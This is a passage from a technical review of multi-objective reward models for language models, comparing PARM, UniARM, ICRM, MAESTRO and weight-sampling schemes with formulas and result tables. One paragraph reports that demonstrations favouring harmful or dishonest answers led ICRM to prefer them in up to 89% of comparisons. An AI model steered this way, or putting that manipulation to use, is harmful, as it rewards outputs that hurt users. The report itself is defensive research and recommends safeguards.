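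r(x, y) = Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎).

Here yₜ is the token at position t, y₍<t₎ is everything before it, and θ is the reward model's parameters. Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of complete responses, where a constant, β_r, multiplies the difference between their total rewards. Each token then has its own share of the reward, although the labels apply to whole responses.

This form tends to score longer responses lower, because log-probabilities are never positive and an extra token cannot raise the total. If tokens average a log-probability of −1 and β_r is 0.01, the value used in the safety experiments, a response that is 100 tokens longer than another starts with a margin of −1. During training, the network can learn to offset this by giving higher probabilities to the tokens of good responses.

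The reward model then guides a frozen model, called the base model, whose parameters never change. At each step, both models assign probabilities to the next token, and the sampler multiplies them:

π̃(yₜ) ∝ π_base(yₜ) · π_θ(yₜ)^(1/β).

In an invented example, the base model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and "Sorry" 0.4, while the reward model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With β = 1, the products are 0.18 and 0.28, so after rescaling, the sampler picks "Sorry" 61% of the time. A smaller β gives the reward model more influence.

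For several objectives, GenARM raises the probability from each objective's reward model to the power wᵢ/β and multiplies the results, which amounts to linear scalarisation at every token. Each objective adds another network to run at every step.

### PARM's low-rank adapter

PARM replaces the separate networks with one reward model whose parameters depend on w. Since a language model has billions of parameters, Lin and colleagues change only a small part of it, using a variant of low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

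Ordinary LoRA freezes an m × n parameter matrix θ₀ and learns a correction BA, where B is m × r, A is r × n, and the rank r is small. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, the correction has 65,536 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

PARM places a small r × r matrix W between B and A and makes it depend on the preference vector:

θ(w) = θ₀ + s B W(w) A,

where s is a fixed scaling factor. The adapter has a part that all preference vectors share and a part that changes with w:

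B W(w) A = B₁W₁A₁ + B₂W₂(w)A₂.

The shared part can learn whatever the objectives have in common, such as how to tell a fluent response from a garbled one. A single linear layer turns the preference vector w into the entries of W₂. In the experiments both parts have rank 4, so w controls only 16 numbers in each adapted matrix. The adapters are in the network's attention layers, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

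Lin and colleagues prove that, for fixed B and A, varying W can reach a space of corrections with r² dimensions, whereas an ordinary LoRA correction lies in a space with r dimensions. At rank 8, that is 64 dimensions rather than 8. The larger space is an advantage only when moving between preference vectors, because for any single w, multiplying W into B gives an ordinary LoRA correction of the same rank. PARM also generates W₂ with a linear layer, so with two objectives the corrections cover only a straight line in the larger space.

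Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a preference vector w from the simplex.
2. Compute the adapter for that w.
3. For each objective, take a batch of comparisons and compute the comparison loss.
4. Multiply each loss by its weight, add them up, and update the adapter matrices and the linear layer by gradient descent.

PARM uses the same B, A and linear layer for every preference vector, so a training step at (0.7, 0.3) also changes the scores at (0.6, 0.4) and at every other vector. This sharing lets PARM generalise to vectors it has not seen, but it also means that a correction at one vector can make the scores at another worse.

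PARM guides the frozen model by computing θ(w) for the user's weights and then applying GenARM's multiplication rule with one reward model instead of several.

The main test was the safety task from PKU-SafeRLHF. Lin and colleagues trained on 8,000 comparisons, guided Alpaca-7B at 11 evenly spaced preference vectors, and scored the text with two existing reward models. PARM reached a hypervolume of 113.38 and a mean inner product of 2.59, compared with 99.34 and 0.80 for GenARM's separately trained models. When the same 7-billion-parameter reward models guided a 65-billion-parameter base model, PARM's lead in hypervolume shrank from 14% to 6% (121.73 against 114.76), but its mean inner product was still almost twice GenARM's.

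PARM's extra pass over the training data cannot fully explain its lead. On a second task, with helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as objectives, both methods had one pass, and the difference in hypervolume was larger, with PARM scoring 82.12 and GenARM 44.38. Generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 seconds with GenARM. This speedup is smaller than the reduction in the number of networks because the base model has to run either way.

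Removing the shared part and giving its rank to the part that depends on w lowered the hypervolume on the safety task from 113.38 to 104.42, while the mean inner product fell only slightly, to 2.38. SVD-LoRA, a simpler design from earlier work on policies, makes W diagonal, so that each objective's weight controls the strength of one fixed direction. It did worse still, with a hypervolume of 101.81 and a mean inner product of 1.62. The shared part therefore seems to matter more for the quality of the outcomes, and a flexible W for matching them to the weights. These are single figures without a measure of variation, so the smaller differences may be noise. Lin and colleagues also tested rewarded soups, which fine-tunes one policy per objective and averages the policies' parameters according to the weights. This method reached a hypervolume of only 69.79 and a mean inner product of only 1.40.

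### UniARM's scale and shift

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue in *UniARM* that PARM's two parts become entangled. The shared part can pick up features that belong to one objective, and the other part may fail to capture what is specific to each objective. Like PARM, their reward model is autoregressive, but it extracts a single set of features from the text and uses the preference vector only to adjust them.

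UniARM starts from a written description of each objective, such as "The response should be cheerful and amusing". The model's embedding layer, which converts tokens into lists of numbers, turns each description into a vector oᵢ. The preference vector then mixes them:

o′ = w₁o₁ + w₂o₂ + … + wₖoₖ.

Inside each adapted layer, the incoming features h first pass through the original matrix and a shared adapter. Two further low-rank products turn o′ into a scale γ and a shift η, which modify the result:

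h′ = (θ₀ + B₁W₁A₁) h,

γ = B₂W_γA₂ o′ and η = B₂W_ηA₂ o′,

h̃ = (1 + γ) ⊙ h′ + η.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting γ = 0.5 multiplies a feature by 1.5, and setting γ = −1 removes the feature, leaving only its shift. When γ and η are both zero, the shared features pass through unchanged, which helps keep early training stable.

The training loss has an additional term too:

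w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₖℓₖ + λ ℓ_overall.

The first k terms are PARM's per-objective losses. For the last term, existing reward models score both responses on every objective, and a program sums each response's scores, weighted by w, and labels the response with the higher total as preferred. The program recomputes this label for each weight vector it draws, a step known as relabelling. Xie and colleagues describe the extra loss as a regulariser that reduces overfitting to single objectives and smooths training.

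The overall label may help for a simpler reason, which is that the per-objective losses alone train a flexible network towards averaged probabilities. In the household-cleaner example, A is labelled more helpful and B more harmless, so the network learns to give A a probability equal to the helpfulness weight w₁. It therefore prefers A once w₁ passes 0.5, as it would for any pair with labels split this way, although the weighted scores in this example favour B until w₁ reaches 0.6.

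With the extra term, the best probability for A becomes

(w₁ + λz) / (1 + λ),

where z is 1 if A wins overall and 0 if B does. In the safety experiments λ is 0.5. At a helpfulness weight of 0.55, the probability for A drops from 0.55 to 0.37, so B now ranks first, as it should. The correction is incomplete, because a pair that should switch at 0.9 would still switch at 0.75. Setting λ to 1 or more would fix the ranking of every such pair. However, it would also make the target jump further at the switching point, and abrupt changes are hard for a network to learn.

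On the safety task, UniARM scored 129.16 for hypervolume and 3.58 for mean inner product. Xie and colleagues also removed UniARM's components one at a time and included PARM's adapter for comparison. In their own run, PARM's hypervolume was lower than the 113.38 originally reported.

| Reward model | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| PARM's adapter | 108.95 | 2.75 |
| UniARM without the shared adapter or the overall-label loss | 99.52 | 2.20 |
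| UniARM without the overall-label loss | 123.53 | 3.23 |
| Full UniARM | 129.16 | 3.58 |

The shared adapter makes by far the largest difference. Without it, UniARM can only amplify, weaken or shift features that the original model already computes, and it does worse than PARM. The overall-label loss adds less than six points of hypervolume. PARM has no such loss, so the fairest comparison of the architectures is between UniARM without it (123.53) and PARM (108.95). Xie and colleagues did not report results for PARM with this loss, which would show how much of the benefit depends on UniARM's design.

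### Smooth but not necessarily correct

PARM's linear layer has a simple consequence for vectors between the anchors. Let eᵢ be the preference vector that puts all the weight on objective i. Because the weights sum to one,

θ(w) = w₁θ(e₁) + w₂θ(e₂) + … + wₖθ(eₖ).

The parameters at any w are a weighted average of the parameters at the corners of the simplex. With two objectives, the parameters move along a straight line as the weight shifts from one objective to the other.

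UniARM also changes its parameters linearly with w, although Xie and colleagues contrast it with this linear combination of parameters. Its mixed embedding is linear in w, the scale and shift are linear in the embedding, and multiplying the features by (1 + γ) is the same as rescaling the rows of the layer's matrix. The two models differ in which parameters change with w.

The score varies smoothly with w, because a small change in w makes a proportionally small change in the parameters and the operations that follow are continuous. The score can still be wrong, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. Attention, for example, multiplies queries by keys, and both depend on w.

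Suppose, as a toy example, that a query and a key both equal 2u − 1, where u is the helpfulness weight. Their product is (2u − 1)², which is 1 at u = 0 and u = 1 but 0 at u = 0.5. If the correct value is 1 throughout, a model trained only at the two ends has no error there but is badly wrong halfway between them. The linear map does not prevent this, but training at vectors in between does, because it penalises the error there.

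A standard result about interpolation limits the size of the error. The weighted margin, as a target, changes linearly with u. Take two anchors whose helpfulness weights differ by h, and suppose the model's margin is within e of the target at both. If the second derivative of the model's margin with respect to u never exceeds K in size, then the error anywhere between the anchors is at most

e + h²K/8.

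In the toy example e is 0, h is 1 and K is 8, so the bound is 1, which equals the error in the middle. Anchors at 0.2 and 0.8 allow an extra error of 0.045K, while anchors 0.1 apart allow only 0.00125K, 36 times less. A developer can't know K in advance for a large network, but can estimate it for a given pair of responses by scoring them at three closely spaced weights and measuring how far the middle margin is from the average of the other two. The bound applies to any smooth weight-conditioned model, including one that passes w through non-linear layers, though such layers can add curvature.

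Xie and colleagues give an example of uneven behaviour. They asked for ways to vandalise a classroom, generated responses at different weights, and scored them with the two existing reward models.

| Helpfulness weight | PARM, helpfulness | PARM, harmlessness | UniARM, helpfulness | UniARM, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3.8 | −33.8 | 2.7 | −14.9 |
| 0.5 | 11.1 | −36.3 | 1.6 | −16.0 |
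| 0.4 | −3.6 | −5.6 | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | −5.7 | 15.7 | −1.8 | 8.9 |
| 0.2 | −5.7 | 15.7 | 1.6 | 17.0 |

With PARM, lowering the helpfulness weight from 0.6 to 0.5 made the response much more helpful and slightly more harmful, the opposite of what a user would want. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.2 left the response unchanged. Xie and colleagues attribute these irregularities to entangled features. UniARM's scores change more evenly, but they also sometimes move in the wrong direction, as when helpfulness rises as its weight falls from 0.3 to 0.2.

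One prompt is weak evidence, and it tests the guided text rather than the reward model's margins. Text can change abruptly even when the reward changes smoothly. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the reward can change which one the sampler picks, and everything after that token may differ. Scoring the same pair of responses at each weight would show whether the reward itself changes abruptly.

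### Demonstrations instead of numbers

All these methods need a list of objectives and a number for each. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) instead conditions a reward model on examples. Its method, ICRM, puts several comparisons in front of the text, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The reward model is supposed to infer the standard behind those choices and apply it to a new pair. A user asks for a trade-off by mixing examples that follow different standards, and their proportions serve as w.

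ICRM gives each response two numbers, a utility and a confidence. The difference between two responses' utilities gives the usual Bradley-Terry probability. Their confidences determine how tightly a Beta distribution, which is a distribution over probabilities, concentrates around that probability. The loss rewards the model for favouring the chosen response and penalises it for moving far from a uniform distribution. This penalty weakens as the number of examples N grows.

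The penalty keeps hard labels from driving the margin up without limit. Hong and colleagues prove that their loss is minimised at a single probability below 1. With their uniform prior, this probability corresponds to a margin of log(1 + N/λ), where N is the number of examples and λ here is the strength of the penalty. At their preferred λ of 0.1, the margin is 2.4 with one example and 5.1 with 16. A reward model conditioned on numeric weights could use a similar penalty.

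To trace trade-off curves, they used two sets of comparisons from RM-Bench: harmless prompts, where the model should prefer an answer, and adversarial prompts, where it should prefer a refusal. They drew 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the examples from the harmless set. As this share rose, accuracy increased smoothly on harmless prompts and fell smoothly on adversarial ones. A version built on Llama-3.2-3B covered a wide range of trade-offs, while one built on Qwen3-4B was highly accurate on both sets at some mixtures.

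This is direct evidence about a reward model, and Hong and colleagues did not train ICRM on deliberate mixtures of conflicting standards. But the trade-off was not hard, because the two sets contain different prompts and an accurate reward model could get nearly everything right without any steering. Both axes on this test are accuracies, so hypervolume cannot exceed 1, and the Qwen3-4B version reached 0.94 with four examples and 0.99 with 32. On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the helpfulness and harmlessness labels can disagree about the same pair, the hypervolume was only 0.38 with four examples and 0.40 with 32. Without the penalty, it was 0.29 and 0.34.

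Mixing examples also has a different effect from setting a weight. In another test, Hong and colleagues reversed a share of the examples and measured how often ICRM followed the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. That rate differed from the share of reversed examples by 0.099 on average with eight examples and 0.076 with 64. So with 30% of the examples reversed, ICRM reverses its ranking on roughly 30% of new pairs. A model that averaged the two opposing preferences on each pair would give the reversed one a 30% probability, and would not change any ranking until more than half the examples were reversed.

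Examples are a coarse way to specify a trade-off. With eight of them, the available shares are 12.5 percentage points apart, so a user cannot ask for 73%. Results also depend on which examples are chosen. With only one, ICRM's accuracy on the chat part of RM-Bench had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across repeated draws. More examples help, but they take up space in an input limited to 16,384 tokens.

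Steering in this way requires dedicated training. When Hong and colleagues gave 64 examples to an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model, its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2% to 67.8%. ICRM's accuracy rose from 60.5% with one example to 70.8% with 64, so it needed many examples to match the ordinary model without any.

Examples can also demonstrate preferences that no vector of non-negative weights can express. Such a vector can make a weight-conditioned reward model ignore harmlessness, by giving it a weight of zero, but cannot make the model reward harm. When the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest responses, ICRM preferred such responses in up to 89% of new comparisons. Hong and colleagues therefore recommend restricting who can supply demonstrations and keeping safety filters active whatever preference the model infers.

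## Sampling training weights over the whole simplex

A network that takes the preference vector w as an input needs vectors to train on. The expected loss E[ ℓ(θ; w) ] averages over vectors drawn from a distribution p, which determines how often each vector is sampled and therefore its share of the training.

If a network could reach the lowest possible loss at every vector at once, the choice of p would hardly matter, because any distribution that covers the whole simplex would lead to the same model. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for policies. With enough capacity, a policy that maximises the expected weighted reward recovers the Pareto front for almost every preference vector. Real networks have limited capacity and training time, and a step that improves the scores at one vector can worsen them at another. The choice of p then determines which vectors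 take priority.

Almost all the experiments on this choice train policies rather than reward models. One of the closest cases to a reward model is the DPO policy of Ren and colleagues, which is also an implicit reward model and is trained on weights drawn from a Dirichlet distribution.

### Grids and uniform draws

The simplest scheme trains equally on each vector in a fixed, evenly spaced grid and on none in between. With two objectives and a spacing of 0.1, the gaps are small. With more objectives, a larger share of the grid points lies on the edge of the simplex, where at least one weight is zero. At the same spacing, 2 of the 11 vectors for two objectives have a zero weight, compared with 30 of 66 for three and 875 of 1,001 for five. These are simple counts, as are the other worked numbers on sampling below.

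Coarser grids make this worse. Zhong and colleagues tested policies with up to ten objectives, and for ten they spaced the weights 0.25 apart, which gives 715 test vectors. None of these vectors puts weight on more than four objectives, because four weights of 0.25 add up to one. A user who cares equally about all ten has a weight vector at an L1 distance of 1.2 from the nearest test vector, and the maximum distance between any two weight vectors is 2.

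Random draws fill the gaps. Under uniform sampling, regions of equal size get equal effort, but the regions near the corners, where one objective has nearly all the weight, shrink quickly as objectives are added. With n objectives, the chance that a particular weight is at least t is (1 − t)^(n−1). Two weights cannot both reach 0.9, so the chance that any one of them does is

n × 0.1^(n−1),

which is 20% for two objectives, 3% for three and 0.05% for five. In 10,000 uniform draws with five objectives, only about five have a weight that high, or one per corner. The largest weight in a draw averages 0.75 with two objectives but only 0.46 with five.

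This neglect matters if users ask for lopsided weights more often than uniform sampling produces them, as they may well do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of children, who need an extremely safe assistant, and chemists, who mostly want a helpful one.

Uniform sampling also places few draws in any particular neighbourhood. For an anchor away from the edges, the region within an L1 distance of 0.1 covers 10% of the simplex with two objectives, 1.5% with three and 0.04% with five. A developer who only needs accuracy in that region can centre the draws on the anchor instead.

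Some methods deliberately exclude the edges of the simplex. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, sample uniformly from the vectors in which every weight is at least some small δ. They train a policy for control tasks and a critic, a network that takes w as input and estimates the future reward on each objective. They combine the rewards non-linearly and prove that the best outcome changes continuously with w on this trimmed simplex.

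A reward model trained towards a weighted margin does not need that protection, since its target changes linearly all the way to the corners. Trimming would only leave the edges untrained, and the untrained share grows with the number of objectives. With δ = 0.05, the region that remains after trimming covers 72% of the simplex for three objectives but only 32% for five, where no weight can exceed 0.8.

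### Extra draws at the corners

The opposite remedy is to draw uniformly most of the time but pick exact corners, such as (1, 0), more often than chance. Zhong and colleagues do this for Panacea, a language-model policy that uses the SVD-LoRA adapter from the previous section, with one direction per objective. They sample the corners "with higher probability" to make each direction serve its own objective, but do not say how much higher.

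The weight wᵢ scales objective i's gradient on direction i twice, once as the strength of the direction and once as the multiplier on the objective's reward. With five objectives and equal weights, both factors are 0.2, so their product is 0.04. The weights also scale the other four objectives' gradients on direction i by 0.04, so they don't distinguish objective i from the rest. At corner i, the product is 1 and the other objectives contribute nothing. PARM's adapter also depends linearly on w, so corner draws might help a weight-conditioned reward model for the same reason.

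However, extra draws at the exact corners add no training samples at the vectors beside them. If 30% of draws go to the three corners of a three-objective simplex and the rest are uniform, the share of draws with a weight of at least 0.9 rises from 3% to 32%, but the share that falls near the corners without hitting them drops from 3% to 2.1%. A network could learn a special response to a weight of exactly 1 and still perform poorly at 0.95.

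Zhong and colleagues compared Panacea with rewarded soups, which trains policies only at the corners of the simplex. The comparison roughly tests what training over the rest of the simplex adds, although the adapters also differ. With reinforcement learning on helpfulness and harmlessness, Panacea's hypervolume was 915, compared with 517 for rewarded soups.

They also trained both methods with DPO and measured how often the implicit reward model ranked labelled pairs correctly, which is direct evidence about reward models. Panacea's advantage was much smaller on this test. Its mean inner product, which here is accuracy weighted by the preference vector, was 0.639 against 0.632 on one base model and 0.653 against 0.641 on another. Covering the interior of the simplex therefore seems to improve generated text far more than rankings. One possible reason is that most pairs have the same correct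 ranking at neighbouring vectors, so a model interpolated from the corners already gets them right.

### Symmetric Dirichlet draws

A symmetric Dirichlet distribution replaces the choice between corners and centre with a single number, the concentration α. Its density is proportional to

w₁^(α−1) × w₂^(α−1) × … × wₙ^(α−1).

At α = 1, every exponent in the density is zero, so the draws are uniform. Below 1, the density rises towards the edges, where some weights are small, so more of the training covers lopsided trade-offs. Above 1, the density peaks at equal weights. For two objectives, the chance that both weights fall between 0.4 and 0.6 is 13% at α = 0.5, 20% at α = 1 and 47% at α = 5.

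The same α has a different effect when the number of objectives changes. The table gives the chance that some weight reaches 0.9.

| Objectives | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 15% | 3% | under 0.0001% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 0.05% | effectively zero |

A developer who adds objectives and wants to keep the corners covered therefore has to lower α.

The best concentration also depends on the objectives. In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) train policies with a method called MO-ODPO. At each step, they draw a preference vector, add it to the prompt and sample two responses from the policy. Separate reward models score both responses on each objective. The drawn vector weights these scores, and the DPO loss favours the response with the higher weighted total. This produces the hard labels discussed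 earlier, recomputed for each draw.

They round the weights to one decimal place, which turns the random draws back into a grid. Rounding also gives the corners less training than the other grid points. With two objectives and α = 1, draws with a first weight below 0.05 round to (0, 1), while those from 0.25 to 0.35 round to (0.3, 0.7). Each corner therefore gets 5% of the training and every other grid point gets 10%.

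Gupta and colleagues varied α on two tasks. On helpfulness and harmlessness, a low α produced a policy that could be helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summarisation, one reward scores full summaries higher, while the other scores factual summaries higher and tends to score short ones higher too. A high α on this task produced nearly the same trade-off whatever the weights. Their best results came with α = 1.0 on the first task and 0.7 on the second.

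A plausible explanation is that the two tasks have different easy solutions. A model can satisfy both corners of the safety task by learning to answer or to refuse, and it needs training on weights between them to learn anything else. A medium-length summary does reasonably well under any weights, so training mostly near the centre does little to move the model away from it.

Such a collapse can also have causes other than sampling. Lee and colleagues reimplemented MO-ODPO on Llama-2-7B with small adapters, tried concentrations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and still got policies that barely responded to the weights. They attribute the failure to their set-up, since Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. They also point out that if the two responses do not differ along both objectives, no choice of w changes the label. The equivalent problem for a reward model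 is a dataset with too few conflicting pairs, which no sampling scheme can make up for.

Uniform draws remain a common default. According to Lee and colleagues, an earlier policy method called conditional language policy (CLP) draws uniformly by fixing α at 1, and its developers found that policies with the weights in the prompt became easier to steer as the distribution narrowed.

### Starting at equal weights and widening

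The schemes described so far sample weights from the same distribution throughout training. Dimitriadis, Frossard and Fleuret (2024), in *Pareto Low-Rank Adapters*, instead start by sampling near equal weights and gradually move towards the edges of the simplex. Their method, PaLoRA, gives each task its own low-rank adapter and mixes the adapters according to w. They tested it on image and regression tasks, not on language models.

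They object to random draws for two reasons. When each batch uses a single vector, consecutive draws near the same corner give the other tasks little weight, and consecutive draws near opposite corners pull the network in opposite directions. Using several random vectors per batch helps, but the vectors can still cluster. With five uniform draws and two objectives, for example, there is a 33% chance that none has a first weight below 0.2.

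PaLoRA uses M evenly spaced vectors for every batch and adds up their losses. It also changes the vectors as training proceeds. If v is one of the evenly spaced vectors and t runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end, the vector in use is

wᵢ = vᵢ^(t/Q) / ( v₁^(t/Q) + … + vₙ^(t/Q) ),

where Q is a constant that controls how far the vectors spread. At t = 0 every power is 1 and all the weights are equal. As the exponent grows, (0.8, 0.2) moves from (0.5, 0.5) through (0.67, 0.33) at an exponent of 0.5 and back to itself at 1. If Q is 0.5, the exponent reaches 2 and the vector ends at (0.94, 0.06). Early effort therefore goes to the centre and later effort to the edges. The justification is that neural networks tend to learn general features first and specialise later.

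Equal weights stay equal under any exponent, so including the equal-weight vector in the original list keeps the centre of the simplex in training to the end. An exact corner such as (1, 0) is also unchanged by any exponent above zero, so a developer who wants a gradual start needs to leave the corners out of the list.

On MultiMNIST, a task of recognising two overlapping digits, Dimitriadis and colleagues counted how many of 11 test vectors gave outcomes on the Pareto front. The front stayed valid throughout training with the deterministic, evenly spaced schedule, but the count fluctuated with random draws. In a wider search, random draws sometimes reached a high hypervolume but often left many vectors with dominated outcomes. Even spacing gave more reliable results and needed fewer vectors per batch.

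Training each batch with M weight vectors takes M passes through the network. A reward model that uses w only in its last layers could process the text once and reuse the result, but a model like PARM, whose adapters change with w, would have to process it again for each vector. The benefit is that the network trains on the same pair of responses with several targets in the same batch. Those targets differ only because of the weights, and a weight-conditioned reward model has to learn these differences.

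A widening schedule starts training the reward model near equal weights. At equal weights, a pair on which the two objectives prefer different responses has an averaged-probability target of 0.5, a tie. The early gradients therefore come mainly from pairs on which the objectives agree, so the network can learn what makes a response good on both objectives before it learns the trade-off.

Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, applied PaLoRA's adapters and schedule to language-model policies with two objectives. Their method, LambdaMix, starts with training weights of (0.5, 0.5) and then widens the range. On a helpfulness and harmlessness task with a 9-billion-parameter model, changing the weights changed LambdaMix's average helpfulness score by up to 1.93, compared with 0.30 for a policy given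 the weights in its prompt. LambdaMix also had a higher hypervolume (0.874 against 0.776).

Those gains come from the adapters and the schedule together. Karouzos and Aletras did not test the schedule separately, but they did test whether the weights have to vary in both the network and the training objective. The helpfulness range fell to 0.12 when they varied the adapter mixture but kept the objective at equal weights, and was 0.14 when they varied the objective but kept the mixture fixed. This supports the earlier point that the same vector has to reach both the input and the target.

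### MAESTRO's adversarial distribution

Every fixed schedule requires a guess about where training will be difficult. Zhong and colleagues noticed that Panacea learned harmlessness quickly and helpfulness later, and suggested adapting the sampling to how fast each objective improves. Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, adapts the sampling to how well the current policy performs.

Lee and colleagues first point out that a policy can have a better average reward than another while doing worse in a difficult region of the simplex. For example, suppose that 10% of the draws fall in the difficult region. Policy 1 gets a weighted reward of 3.5 in the easy region and 0.5 in the difficult one, while policy 2 gets 3 and 1. Ordinary training would select policy 1 because its average is higher (3.2 against 2.8), even though its reward in the difficult region is half that of policy 2. Lee and colleagues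 prove that this can happen whenever the difficult region has less than half the probability.

MAESTRO therefore trains the policy against the least favourable distribution in a family:

max over θ, min over α, of E[ J(θ; w) ], with w drawn from Dirichlet(α₁, …, αₙ).

Here J(θ; w) is the average weighted reward that the policy earns when its prompt specifies w. Each objective now has its own concentration αᵢ. The ratios between the concentrations determine where the draws centre, and their total determines how tightly the draws cluster. The "adversary" consists only of these concentrations and the rule that updates them.

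Training starts from uniform draws, with every αᵢ equal to 1, and repeats these steps:

1. Take eight prompts and draw a preference vector for each from the current Dirichlet distribution.
2. Let the policy write a response to each prompt under its vector, and score the response on every objective.
3. Convert the rewards to scores relative to the batch, and combine each response's scores using its own weights. Call the result Rⱼ for response j.
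4. Estimate how the average result would change with each concentration, and update the concentrations to lower it.
5. Draw new vectors from the updated distribution for 64 prompts, and train the policy on the responses with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

The estimate in step 4 is

gᵢ = average over j of (Rⱼ − b) × ( log wⱼᵢ − E[log wᵢ] ),

where wⱼᵢ is the weight on objective i in draw j and b is the average of the Rⱼ. The expected logarithm is ψ(αᵢ) − ψ(α₁ + … + αₙ), where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. If the policy does badly when objective i has an unusually large weight, gᵢ is negative. The update is

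αᵢ ← αᵢ × e^(−ηgᵢ),

with a step size η of 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three. A negative gᵢ makes αᵢ larger, and future draws then put more weight on objective i.

As a toy example, suppose two draws from the uniform starting distribution are (0.8, 0.2), with a result of 0.3, and (0.2, 0.8), with a result of 0.7, so b is 0.5. The expected logarithm is −1, which makes g₁ about −0.14 and g₂ about +0.14. The concentrations become 1.014 and 0.986, and the average weight on the first objective moves from 0.5 to 0.507. A single update changes the distribution only slightly, but if the weakness persists, repeated updates shift it steadily.

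Unlike adding or subtracting, multiplication can never make a concentration negative. Lee and colleagues also keep every αᵢ between 0.001 and 100. Without the lower limit, the estimate of gᵢ could become arbitrarily noisy, because the logarithm of a weight near zero is a very large negative number.

#### The rank-based score

Raw rewards would cause trouble in step 4. An objective with numerically larger rewards would dominate gᵢ, and the scale of the rewards would change the size of the step. Lee and colleagues therefore compare each response with the other seven in the batch, one objective at a time:

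score of response j on objective m = average over the others k of σ( τ(rⱼₘ − rₖₘ) ).

A response far above the rest scores close to 1, and one far below scores close to 0. With a very large τ, the score would be a pure rank. The score uses τ = 1, which keeps some information about the size of the differences. The policy still trains on the raw weighted rewards.

Rescaling each reward by its minimum and maximum gave similar results but requires knowing the range in advance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the rank-based update is a heuristic, not an exact gradient of the minimax objective.

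The formula also implies that a policy that ignores the weights has an expected result of 0.5 for every weight vector, because its responses rank no better or worse under one vector than under another. The adversary then has no signal to follow, so it cannot make the policy start responding to w, though it can redirect training once the policy has begun to do so.

#### Why the adversary is a distribution

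A Dirichlet distribution with limited concentration spreads training over a neighbourhood of preference vectors. Lee and colleagues reject the most demanding adversary, which would pick only the worst vector at each step, because only improvements at that vector would count in training, and the target would jump whenever another vector became the worst.

That spread makes the objective slightly less strict than the true worst case. If the weighted reward changes by at most L per unit of L1 distance, the difference for two objectives is about 0.14L when the concentrations are capped at 100. The draws can still become narrow, since the weights have a standard deviation of only 0.035 when both concentrations are 100.

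A Dirichlet distribution also has a limited range of shapes. With two objectives, it can have one peak in the interior or concentrate at both ends, but it cannot have peaks at 0.3 and 0.7 with little probability at 0.5. If the difficult vectors lie in two separate interior regions, the adversary has to either sample everything between them too or undersample one of the regions.

### What the adversary added

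To isolate the adversary's effect, Lee and colleagues also trained policies with fixed concentrations of 0.5, 1 and 5 on two pairs of objectives. A concentration of 5 did best on harmlessness and helpfulness but worst on humour and helpfulness, where its Pareto front collapsed. Sampling weights nearer the edges of the simplex recovered the front. The adversarial version matched or beat all three fixed concentrations on both pairs.

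Its lead was modest on harmlessness and helpfulness, where it covered the same range as the policy with α = 5 but with better trade-offs. On humour and helpfulness, its lead was substantial. Gupta and colleagues, using a different model and training algorithm, also found that a low concentration hurt on helpfulness and harmlessness. A developer with one pair of objectives may get most of the benefit by trying a few fixed concentrations. That becomes less practical with more objectives, especially if each needs its own concentration.

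The main experiments used Llama-2-7B with two assistant datasets and one summarisation dataset. Each pair of objectives had 11 evenly spaced test vectors. The table shows averages over five runs for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful prompts. The worst weighted reward is the lowest among the 11 vectors. Rewards-in-Context puts target rewards in the prompt, and Bone Soups averages the parameters of policies trained on mixtures of the objectives.

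| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Worst weighted reward | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 1.32 | 0.76 | 8.95 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 1.12 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.98 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

Training one policy for each of the 11 vectors took 101.94 GPU hours, and MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded those policies' results. The improvement in the worst weighted reward is the most relevant here because that is what the adversary targets. But the methods differ in much more than their sampling. For example, Panacea puts the weights into adapters rather than the prompt. Only the test with fixed concentrations therefore isolates the adversary's effect.

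MAESTRO's advantage nearly disappeared on summarisation. Its hypervolume was 1.478 against 1.470 for Bone Soups, a difference well within the variation between runs, and Bone Soups had the better worst case. Lee and colleagues attribute this to how little the summarisation objectives conflict. On the assistant task, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked only 26% of response pairs the same way, so improving one objective usually hurt the other. On summarisation the figure was about 44%, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores. When the best response is similar at every vector, the choice of training vectors matters little.

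MAESTRO's difficulty measure also has a problem. A low weighted reward may mean that the policy is failing, or only that the objectives conflict and nothing better is possible. Suppose the best outcomes are (4, 0), (2.5, 2.5) and (0, 4). A perfect policy earns 4 at either corner and 2.5 at equal weights, so the adversary would keep choosing equal weights even though the policy has nothing left to learn there. Lee and colleagues observed much higher weighted rewards at the corners than near the centre, and they take this as reassurance that the adversary does not collapse onto a single objective. A fairer measure would be the gap between the policy's reward and the best achievable reward at each weight vector, but finding that gap requires a specialist policy for each vector.

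### An adversary for reward models

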